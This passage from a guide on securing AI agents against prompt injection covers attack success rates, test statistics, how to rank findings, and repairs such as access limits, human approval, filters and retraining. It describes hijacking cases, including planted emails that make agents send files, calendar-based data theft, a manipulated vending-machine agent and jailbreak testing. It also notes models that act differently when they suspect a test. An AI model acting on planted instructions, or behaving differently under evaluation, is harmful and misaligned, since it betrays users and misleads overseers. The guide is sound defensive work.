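Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters. Calling the rates an upper bound still seems a little too reassuring, because the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners and leaves out attacks that worked but showed in the reply. A skilled attacker who doesn't care about concealment could do better in the same setting.

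### Rates for more recent models

Gray Swan now runs its second competition in repeated rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and models for each round to keep pace with attackers and defenders. A model's rate in one round is therefore not directly comparable with another model's rate in the next.

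Developers have made progress on older tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of one of Anthropic's reports, lists an attack success rate of 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview for a single attempt on the ART benchmark, and nearly zero after 100 attempts. The Decoder reports that in another Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software.

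Other tests produced less favorable results. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested complete agents in simulated workplaces, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents reading web content, with up to 64 attempts per task and attacks that adapted to failures. OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. VentureBeat covers the browser tests of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic published in May.

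| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's software, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, without safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
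| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Web tasks, up to 64 adapted attempts | 30.66% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5 | Web tasks, up to 64 adapted attempts | 65.23% | *BrowseSafe++* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated workplaces, in Anthropic's agent software | 9.5% | *DTap* |
| GPT-5.4 | Simulated workplaces, in OpenAI's agent software | 58.1% | *DTap* |

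The rows in this table are not directly comparable because they differ in the attackers' skill, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the tasks. For example, attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt in the public competition and 4.7% in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Results for one model can also vary widely within a single report. The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat describes it, recorded no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

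The measured compromise rate also depends on the grader. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that 19.6% of its runs were compromised when a language model graded them and 15.4% when a set of fixed checks did. Newer and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also compromised in 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on the user's legitimate tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A company could reasonably call that drop a failure even when the attacker gained nothing.

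A particular company's chance of suffering a breach depends on how often anyone attacks it, as well as on these percentages. If the office assistant receives 20 hostile emails a month and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over a year is about 70%. At two hostile emails a year, it is about 1%.

### When no attack succeeds

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, testers would see 300 failed attempts in a row about 5% of the time. So 300 failures rule out rates above about 1% at the conventional 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. For about 30 or more attempts with no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

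| Attempts, all failed | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that never succeeds in a small test may still have a high success rate. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of hostile instructions stored in an agent's memory, ran ten trials for each combination of attacks and found no successes in several of them. Each of those results is compatible with an attack that works a quarter of the time. The lack of successes in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 is stronger evidence, but it is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios. If engineers repair the office assistant and the original attack then fails 40 times in a row, they can be fairly sure that the repair helped, because at the old success rate of 15%, only about one in 670 sets of 40 attempts would contain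 no successes. However, 40 attempts are too few to establish that the new rate is below 5%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts resemble a random sample of the attacks that matter. Repeating one email three hundred times shows very little about how the agent would respond to any other email. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

Weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, as Google points out in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks on their first, unmodified try, depending on the agent. Once the attacker could revise them, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. Some of that increase reflects having up to 64 tries instead of one, but the order of the models also changed. GPT-5.5 had looked about four times as resistant as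 Sonnet 5 to the original attacks, but was about twice as vulnerable to the adapted ones.

An agent can also pass for reasons that have nothing to do with security. In the *DTap* tests, the open-weight model OSS-120B had a lower attack success rate than the GPT models because it could take in less text and missed some of the planted instructions. A version that could take in more text might do worse. In *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.2 never carried out one particular attack, but it did not recognise the text as malicious and moved it to another file. Opus 4.7 recognised and refused a different stored instruction but left it for the user to delete, so it was still there in later sessions. A grader that checks only for the harmful action would pass both agents.

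Some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) examines Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, internal signals linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The audits covered general behaviour, so the 43% does not carry over directly to hijacking tests. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting little about the direction or size of the effect. An agent that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, which would make a clean result too optimistic. It might also treat the harm as imaginary and comply more readily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

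Finally, real use may differ from the test in ways that nobody thought to record. A simulated mailbox is tidier than a real one, and employees paste in odd documents, leave sessions open for days and connect new tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note added six days after publication, that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The same applies to a deploying organisation's own tests. A fair report of a test that found no failures would state the number of attempts, the kinds of attack, whether testers adapted them, and the agent's version and permissions.

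Published rates can still be useful for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply under attack and argues that comparative testing can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. This argument holds as long as the models face the same test. In the first round of Gray Swan's second competition, participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout. The generous conditions may have raised all the rates, but they can't easily explain why one model's rate was 17 times another's.

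A comparison is more convincing when different tests agree. *DTap* and *BrowseSafe++* used different tasks and attacks, and in both the most resistant Claude model was considerably harder to hijack than the GPT models. But in *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 78.81% of tasks, more often than they beat GPT-5.5, so a buyer needs results for the exact model they are considering. Large gaps that reappear across tests can help a buyer choose, but a difference of one percentage point in a developer's own report probably shouldn't affect the decision. A company can compare two versions of its own agent in the same way, even if neither version's attack success rate predicts what will happen in daily use.

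### Ranking the findings

Success rate alone is a poor guide to urgency, as CAISI's five hijacking tasks show. According to CAISI, the malicious program task had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks. Stealing the user's largest files had a low success rate, but its consequences were far worse than those of sending an innocuous email. The table gives one possible order for an organisation whose agent can do all five, based on illustrative judgements about harm and recovery.

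| Rank | Hijacking task | Harm | Chance of undoing it | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run a malicious program | Control of the user's computer and a possible route to others | Poor, since the attacker may have spread before anyone notices | An agent that can download and run programs |
| 2 | Steal and delete files, then demand a ransom | Disclosure and loss of important data | Backups can restore the files, but nobody can recall the copies | Permission to read, send and delete files |
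| 3 | Send phishing emails to the people the user is meeting | Theft of other people's logins or data | Partial, if a warning reaches recipients before they click | Recipients who follow the link |
| 4 | Send out a two-factor code | Access to one account | Often good, if the owner acts quickly | Usually the password, and good timing |
| 5 | Send an innocuous email | Slight embarrassment | Rarely necessary | Nothing more |

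Rough arithmetic can test such a ranking. Suppose the innocuous email works 90% of the time and costs $100 in wasted effort, while the theft works 5% of the time and costs $500,000. The expected loss per attempt is $90 for the email and $25,000 for the theft. The theft would have the higher expected loss until its success rate fell below about 0.02%, and testers would need to see roughly 17,000 failed attempts in a row to show that it had.

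Expected loss is less helpful when the damage is hard to price or when one event could ruin the organisation. In those cases, it seems safer to group findings by the worst credible harm and whether anyone could reverse it, and to use the success rate only to order findings within each group. However, a team with many severe but far-fetched findings could then spend months on them while small losses mount up elsewhere. Considering how much access the attacker would need helps, because a finding that requires an administrator's password can usually wait behind one that requires only an email address.

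Ranking also depends on what the agent can do. If the office assistant cannot run programs, the first row of the table does not apply. If it can send mail but not delete files, the theft is still serious because nobody can reverse the disclosure. A finding that involves concealment should rank higher, since the organisation loses time it could have used to warn people or change passwords.

Low-ranked findings can contain evidence about more serious ones. A harmless email to a stranger shows that the agent will follow planted instructions and that the mail tool accepts unknown recipients, and the file theft depends on both weaknesses. Engineers should link the two records before anyone closes the email finding as trivial, and they may find that one repair fixes both problems.

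On this basis, the office assistant's finding belongs near the top of the list. Any outsider who knows the employee's address can try the attack and easily repeat it. At 15% per attempt, ten independent emails would have about an 80% chance of at least one success, although CAISI's results suggest the real figure would be somewhat lower. The lost contracts could not be recovered, and the attack triggered no alert during the test. The finding should rank above one in which, say, a colleague can get the assistant to misstate a meeting time in six attempts out of ten.

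## Repairing an agent that is already in use

Employees are still using the office assistant while engineers decide what to do about a high-priority finding. The deploying organisation can block mail to outside addresses the same afternoon, but a model that resists the attack better may be months away. Repairs therefore tend to start with a quick restriction that stops the harm, followed by a slower change that restores as much of the lost usefulness as seems safe.

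If the attack has already happened in real use, the engineers also have to look for anything it left behind. Microsoft's red team frequently combined indirect prompt injection with memory poisoning, in which hostile instructions get into the agent's stored notes. After a single success, the agent carried the instructions into later sessions. Blocking the original email would not remove those notes. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return it to a known good state, and it makes sense to keep earlier versions of its memory too.

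### The order of repairs

An organisation should usually consider the repairs in this table from the top down.

| Repair | For the office assistant | Main cost | Effect on an attack nobody has seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool or access | Take away the tool that sends mail | The employee has to send every message | Stops every attack that needs the tool |
| Narrow the tool or access | Allow mail only to colleagues and existing clients | Someone has to maintain the list | Stops every attack that needs a recipient outside the list |
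| Require human approval | Hold each message to a new address until the employee agrees | Time and attention | Stops the attack if the employee notices something wrong |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Scan incoming mail for hostile instructions and outgoing mail for confidential files | Some legitimate messages get blocked | Uncertain |
| Retrain the model | Ask the developer to train the model against this kind of attack | Slow and expensive, and usually outside the organisation's control | Uncertain |

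Removing or narrowing an agent's access relies on fixed rules in software, while human approval relies on the reviewer paying attention. Filtering and retraining mostly rely on a model judging text correctly, which the model failed to do in the original failure.

Many agents have tools that their users don't need. If employees only want summaries from the office assistant, the organisation can remove its sending tool. If they also want it to answer clients, the organisation can let it write to clients already in the address book and require approval for messages to anyone else. A filter and a better model are still worth having against the remaining attacks, such as a hostile email from a client whose account an attacker has taken over.

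The order doesn't suit every finding. Milliman's travel assistant told a customer that competing hotels had lost their licences, using only its database search, which it can't work without. A better repair would restrict which database fields hotel owners can edit and the model can read, with a check on the reply as a second layer. Removal also creates a risk that rarely appears in the plan, which is that employees who lose a useful function may start pasting the same files into another AI product that nobody has tested.

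### Why limits hold against unknown attacks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and a few of the lies will succeed. The worker's employer therefore sets rules for the worker and also caps refunds in the payment software, which limits the refund even when the worker believes a lie.

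OpenAI warns that filters placed in front of an agent don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting misinformation, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that read like a routine message about staff restructuring and worked half the time in testing. A permission check only compares the recipient with a list, so better wording doesn't help an attacker get past it.

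The chance that an attack attempt causes harm is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that it hijacks the agent and *q* is the chance that the harmful action then goes through. Filters and retraining reduce *p*, but it rises again when an attacker finds a new approach. Permissions reduce *q*, and if the agent's account cannot perform the action, *q* is zero however high *p* is. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of attacks on the office assistant from 15% to 1.5%. An attacker who sends 100 independent emails still has about a 78% chance of at least one success. If the mail server rejects all outside addresses, and the rule works, the chance of losing files by email to an outsider is zero however many emails the attacker sends.

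A limit on an agent's access covers only the actions someone thought of. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models. In one scenario, the attacker shares a calendar event with the user, and the hijacked model writes the user's passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. A ban on outside email would not prevent this. Engineers who narrow access therefore have to list every route by which data can leave, including shared calendars, shared documents and web requests.

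A limit can also be too generous. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI tested on an agent running a vending machine in its office. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest allowed, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. The minimum price apparently still applied after the hijacking, but a single minimum for all items protects only the cheap ones. A minimum tied to each item's cost would have removed most of the loss. The cancelled order calls for a different rule. Application code should check that the authenticated user has authority for every tool call, as TechRepublic recommends for agents generally. Neither rule depends on recognising the attack. OpenAI was testing new safeguards for the machine when it published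 the results.

Some controls fall between a limit and a filter. ChatGPT's Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Safe Url relies on detection, so it can still miss things. But it checks outgoing data, and an attacker has less freedom to disguise that data than to reword an email. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions go further, although they are hard to add to a finished product.

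### Retraining against the attacks that testers find

An agent that browses the web and acts on what it reads can't avoid hostile text, and many of its useful actions are also dangerous. Developers of such agents therefore put a lot of work into the model itself. Google DeepMind used its red-teaming findings to train Gemini 2.5. It first generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information. Its automated red team then planted in them thousands of attacks that had worked. Finally, the team produced a safe response to each attack, in which the model ignored the planted instructions and completed the user's task, and trained the model on those responses. The developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour instead of showing it an example answer.

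Shi and colleagues tested the result with old and new attacks. Two of their methods, TAP and Actor Critic, generate attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search builds them from random-looking text.

| Attacks | Tool the attacker misused | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0 | Five tools | 92% | 18% |
| New, TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
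| New, TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| New, Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| New, Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New, Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New, Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say they would have wrongly concluded that the repair had succeeded if they had stopped at the drop from 92% to 18%. An attacker who started again with TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. The training nearly eliminated attacks made of odd strings but helped much less against fluent ones. It also covered only attacks that the red team's own methods could produce, and they accept that the protection against other kinds of attack is "unquantifiable". They didn't find that the model became less useful, which had been a common worry about this sort of training.

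Adding a fixed warning after the outside material in the model's input reduced the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning told the model not to reveal private information. Most of the protection seems to come from the warning rather than the retraining, because the older Gemini 2.0 with the same warning had a rate of 10.8%. The comparison covers only one scenario, in which the attacker needed just one extra action, so it may not show that a warning generally protects better than retraining. Shi and colleagues think the warning is probably too closely suited to that simple setting. It could also stop users from sharing their own details when they want to.

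OpenAI set up a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites where the user has logged in. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a model to attack the agent. The model proposes an attack, tries it in a simulator, and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it several times before submitting it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives the company's model an advantage. In one test, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

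The attacks were of a class OpenAI had not seen before, and in December 2025 the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI can also use records of successful attacks to find repairs outside the model, such as changes to monitoring or the standing instructions. It copies methods used by real attackers and feeds them into the same cycle. The announcement contains no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the repair helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and still advises people to use the agent without logging in to websites when the task allows it.

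GPT-Red, the 2026 successor, trained against a group of defending models that improved at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks. In a copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The success rate of one class of attack fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in needless refusals.

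GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user. The 3.77% failure rate for indirect attacks is more relevant to the office assistant. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks.

These gains are real, but much of the test came from the same attacker that supplied the training data. Google's experience with old and new attacks is a reason to use a different attacker for the final test. OpenAI did this for half the prompts in a related set of tests, which tried to get harmful answers out of GPT-6 Astra. Those prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. A deploying organisation can do something similar on a small scale by asking testers who had no part in the repair to attack the new version.

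### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence. Some of the defences are meant to prevent hijacking, and others are meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

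| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it | From as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% for two defences |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to ignore planted instructions | From 2% with fixed attacks to 96% for one defence |
| Separate filters | Use another model to flag hostile text | Over 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth |
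| Hidden checks | Run a second, secret task to reveal whether the outside text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% for one defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The automated attacks repeatedly write candidates, try them, score the results and use the best ones to write more. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all.

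The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and an automated search that could see each filter's confidence score, which a criminal sending emails to a company usually can't. The study was designed to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much time or money that would take. The tests also differed from one defence to another, so the filter with the 71% result isn't necessarily the best of the four. But the study suggests that when a supplier advertises a 1% success rate for known attacks, a company may learn almost nothing from that figure about how well the product would resist a determined attacker.

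All twelve defences were meant to make the model behave properly or to detect that something was wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or detector to recognise attacks. None of the defences took away a tool or reduced an account's permissions, so the study doesn't measure how well such access limits work. Support for those limits comes from how they operate and from direct tests of whether the software enforces them.

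Nasr and colleagues still call filters "useful" but "limited". They note that filters are easy to install and stop careless attackers, but found that combining several did not solve the problem. Results for added layers were more encouraging in Anthropic's browser tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that newer models alone reduced the attack success rate only from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and that safeguards then cut it almost to zero. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and never with two added layers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run.

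The fall from 3.7% to zero may be partly because the second layer checks actions, so an attacker who gets a message past the scanner still has to get a harmful action past the second layer. Whether the figure stays at zero will depend on whether attackers can study both layers and adapt. An organisation that uses such a product should confirm that the safeguards are on, because turning them off to save time would bring the figure back to 3.7%.

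### Making human approval harder to defeat

Microsoft's red team defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. In several engagements, the testers achieved serious results, such as stealing data, when all a person had done was start the agent. Microsoft doesn't publish counts, and its testers are probably better than most attackers. Even so, many organisations rely on human approval when they can't think of another repair, and on this evidence it needs as much design and testing as any other security control.

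Microsoft's first recommendation is to split compound actions before they reach the approver. Suppose the purchasing agent asks to "update the supplier's record and settle the outstanding balance". The approver should see a change of bank details and a payment of $18,000 as separate requests, and can then refuse one without refusing both. Splitting won't catch a series of small steps that add up to something nobody would have approved as a single request. Keeping a running total can help, for instance if the system requires a new approval when payments to one supplier pass a monthly limit.

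The approval screen should also take its summary from the tool call. If the agent writes the description, an attacker who controls the agent controls what the approver reads. The office assistant might describe a message as "the update the client asked for". Software that reads the tool call could instead display the recipient's address, a note that the employee has never written to it, and the names of the three attached contracts.

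Actions should require more approval when they could do more damage or would be harder to reverse. The office assistant can save a draft without asking. A message to a colleague might need only a log entry, and a message to a new outside address should need the employee's agreement. For the purchasing agent, a change of bank details followed by a large payment might need approval from two people, one of whom calls the supplier on a number already on file.

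Fixed triggers determine when the agent has to ask the user. ASD's ACSC wants designers or operators to decide this, never the agent. An instruction such as "ask the user if the message seems risky" leaves the decision to the model, and an attacker who has hijacked the model has probably influenced that decision. A rule in the harness that stops every message to a new outside address applies regardless of the model's assessment.

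Microsoft also advises organisations to monitor how often agents ask for approval. A sudden increase may be a sign of attack, but a steady high rate is also a problem. Suppose an approver receives 80 requests a day and takes 20 seconds on each. That takes about 27 minutes, and few people will read the eightieth request carefully. If better triggers reduce the number to four, the approver can spend two minutes on each and still save about 19 minutes. Fewer requests can therefore make the control stronger, as long as the removed requests concern actions that are easy to reverse.

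Retesting a human approval step has to include the people who approve requests. With management's permission, testers could mix a few harmful requests on invented accounts into an ordinary day's work and count how many the approvers refuse. If approvers let half of them through, the approval screen or the conditions that trigger an approval request need more work, and reminding approvers to be careful probably won't be enough.

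### From report to repair in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It could do research, operate a web browser on a remote computer and connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lists a terminal, a tool for running commands and programs, with limited network access. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product.

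OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them, but on further analysis it found that hijacking the agent could get past those protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

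A team that ranked the two flaws separately, as ordinary software faults that nobody could exploit, might have left them unfixed for months. They became urgent only when combined with a weakness in the model. This is a good reason to have conventional security testers and AI testers work together on the same system, and to reassess low-ranked findings when someone discovers a new way to hijack the agent.

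OpenAI could move quickly because it controlled the model, the harness and the computers they ran on. A company that buys its agent would have had to wait for the supplier to fix it. More recent repairs have also been fairly quick. SecurityWeek describes a 2026 flaw called AgentForger, which involved a hidden agent with access to services the user had already connected. The security company Zenity disclosed it to OpenAI on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it four days later.

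In its account of the CAISI case, OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed or give an attack success rate after the fix. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the collaboration found security issues and led to improvements, but refers readers to the companies for details. The public record therefore supports the claim that the repair was fast, but doesn't show how well it withstood a new attack.

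From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT Agent, to help make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of the filters. In several cases, the fault was a configuration that let harmful material in or out without passing through a filter, which further filter training could not have fixed.

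The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a version, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. OpenAI reports that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an outsider trying the same would probably lose their account before finishing. Attackers could still break the filter, but it made attacks slow and easy to notice, which is a sensible measure of success for a filter.

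### Breaking the attack on the purchasing agent

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies call the hijacked purchasing agent in their example a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone uses to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. They list their recommended controls separately, but the controls are fairly easy to match to the example.

| Point in the attack | Repair that breaks the chain there | What it costs | What the retest must show |
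|---|---|---|---|
| The compromised tool runs in the agent's workflow | An approved list of tools and versions, which staff recheck regularly | Slower updates and regular reviews | The agent cannot load an unlisted or altered version |
| The tool gains the use of the agent's broad access | Least privilege, with separate agents for reading contracts and preparing payments | More accounts to set up and maintain | A tester who fully controls the tool can reach only what its own task needs |
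| The agent acts on a request from someone without authority | A fresh check of the requester's authority for every action | Changes to the finance system and slight delays | The finance system rejects the request even when the agent passes it on |
| The agent alters a contract or approves a payment | Human approval, and credentials that the system issues for one action and then cancels | Approvers' time and some late payments | Nothing goes through without approval, and the approver sees the real payee, amount or changed clause |
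| The audit log looks normal | Logs that name the original requester and the tool, which the agent cannot edit | Storage and some false alarms | Staff notice the test payment and trace it to the tool |
| The organisation finds out late | Saved versions of contracts and a short delay before money leaves | Storage and slower payment | Staff restore the contract and stop the payment in time |

The quickest repair is to remove the agent's power to approve payments. The agent can still compare quotes and prepare the payment for a member of staff to approve. This protects the money against any attack that relies on the agent approving a payment, including attacks that don't involve the compromised tool. It doesn't protect the contracts, so the organisation should also remove the agent's permission to edit them, or save its edits as drafts.

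The approved list of tools breaks the chain earliest, but if the minor tool was already on the list when the attacker compromised it, the agent will keep using it until somebody rechecks that version. Least privilege is a better main repair because it is designed on the assumption that one of the tools will eventually fail. It also takes the longest, since someone has to work out what each part of the workflow needs, and a limit that is too tight will stop legitimate orders.

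The time spent on approvals depends greatly on which payments need them. If the organisation makes 300 payments a month and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take 25 hours. If approval is needed only for payments to new payees, to changed bank details or above a set amount, and there are 20 of these a month, checking them would take an hour and 40 minutes and probably cover most of the risk. The remaining risk is a long series of small payments to an established supplier, which the monthly limit should catch.

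The scenario also includes other agents that trust the purchasing agent's output. A retest of the purchasing agent alone could pass while an altered contract still reaches the other agents, so testers should trace the contract to the agents that act on it. A simpler solution is not to let an agent approve payments at all. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, excludes approving payments. An organisation that decides otherwise should be able to explain what it gains by taking the risk.

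### When to close a finding

Blocking the office assistant's external email contains the problem but does not resolve it, and administrators tend to lift temporary restrictions. A few weeks later, someone needs external email and an administrator restores it, while the register still lists the problem as solved.

The right retest depends on the repair. For an access limit, testers can bypass the model and send the forbidden request straight to the tool. If the mail server should reject outside addresses, they try emailing one, then a mailing list with outside members, then try a shared calendar event and a shared document. The rule should produce the same result every time, so it is more useful to look for missed routes than to repeat one request hundreds of times.

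Testing a filter or a retrained model takes many more attempts because its response can vary. Forty failed repeats of the original attack would not be enough. The testers should also know how the repair works and have time to develop attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and a short test by people who know nothing about the defence is particularly weak evidence that it works.

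The organisation can reasonably close a finding when all of the following are true:

- The original attack no longer causes the harm, in enough attempts to support the success rate the organisation wants to claim.
- Testers who understand the repair have tried to get round it and to reach the same harm by other routes.
- Records from outside the agent, such as the mail server's log, confirm the results.
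- The agent still completes its ordinary tasks about as well as before.
- The repair is active in the version that employees use, and nobody has found leftover instructions, accounts or credentials from the attack.
- A named person has accepted the residual risk, and the attack has become a regression test.

The check on ordinary tasks is easy to skip under pressure. An assistant that refuses to read any email with an attachment would pass every security retest in the list, but employees would soon stop using it. Milliman set limits for its filter on both missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests, and the same approach works for any repair.

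Some findings will never meet these conditions. If employees need the office assistant to write to strangers, no access limit can block every stolen file without also blocking legitimate messages, so the organisation has to rely partly on approval, filters and the model. The finding should stay open, and its record should include the attack's measured success rate, the restrictions in force and a review date. The named person can accept the remaining risk for a while or withdraw the function until a better repair exists.

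## Design decisions to settle before an agent is built

The office assistant's main weakness is that the same model reads strangers' emails, opens the employee's files and decides when to send mail. Engineers can put limits around that model, but they can't easily separate its three jobs while people are using it. A company that replaces the assistant can separate the jobs from the start, provided its designers know how the old one failed.

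That knowledge is easy to lose. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) warn that when an organisation retires an AI system, it may forget how to recognise the system's failures while staff keep outdated assumptions about what the system could do. They consider records of those failures valuable for whoever builds the successor. The findings first need to be rewritten as requirements that testers can check against any design. For example, "The filter missed a hostile email" concerns one filter, which the new product may not have, so it could be rewritten as "Text in an incoming email cannot determine who receives a file".

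The table does this for the office assistant's main finding and two other plausible ones.

| Finding in the old assistant | Requirement for the new one | Check before there is code |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email made it send files to a stranger | Outside text cannot choose a recipient or an attachment | Trace every path from the inbox to the sending tool on the design diagram |
| Hostile instructions stayed in its memory | Notes taken from outside text never act as instructions later | List which parts can write to memory and which parts read it |
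| The theft triggered no alert | The log links each message to a person, a task and the material the agent read | Write out the log of a past attack and ask an analyst to reconstruct it |

### Testing an idea and a diagram

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming starts too late. Military red teams challenged plans before anyone acted on them, whereas AI companies mostly attack systems they have already built. The paper divides a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and sets tasks for testers in each. At inception, they ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might harm, how an adversary could misuse it and what it must never do. At the design stage, they look for ways components could interact badly, data could be corrupted or users could rely on the system too much. They also check that people will be able to monitor and control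 it.

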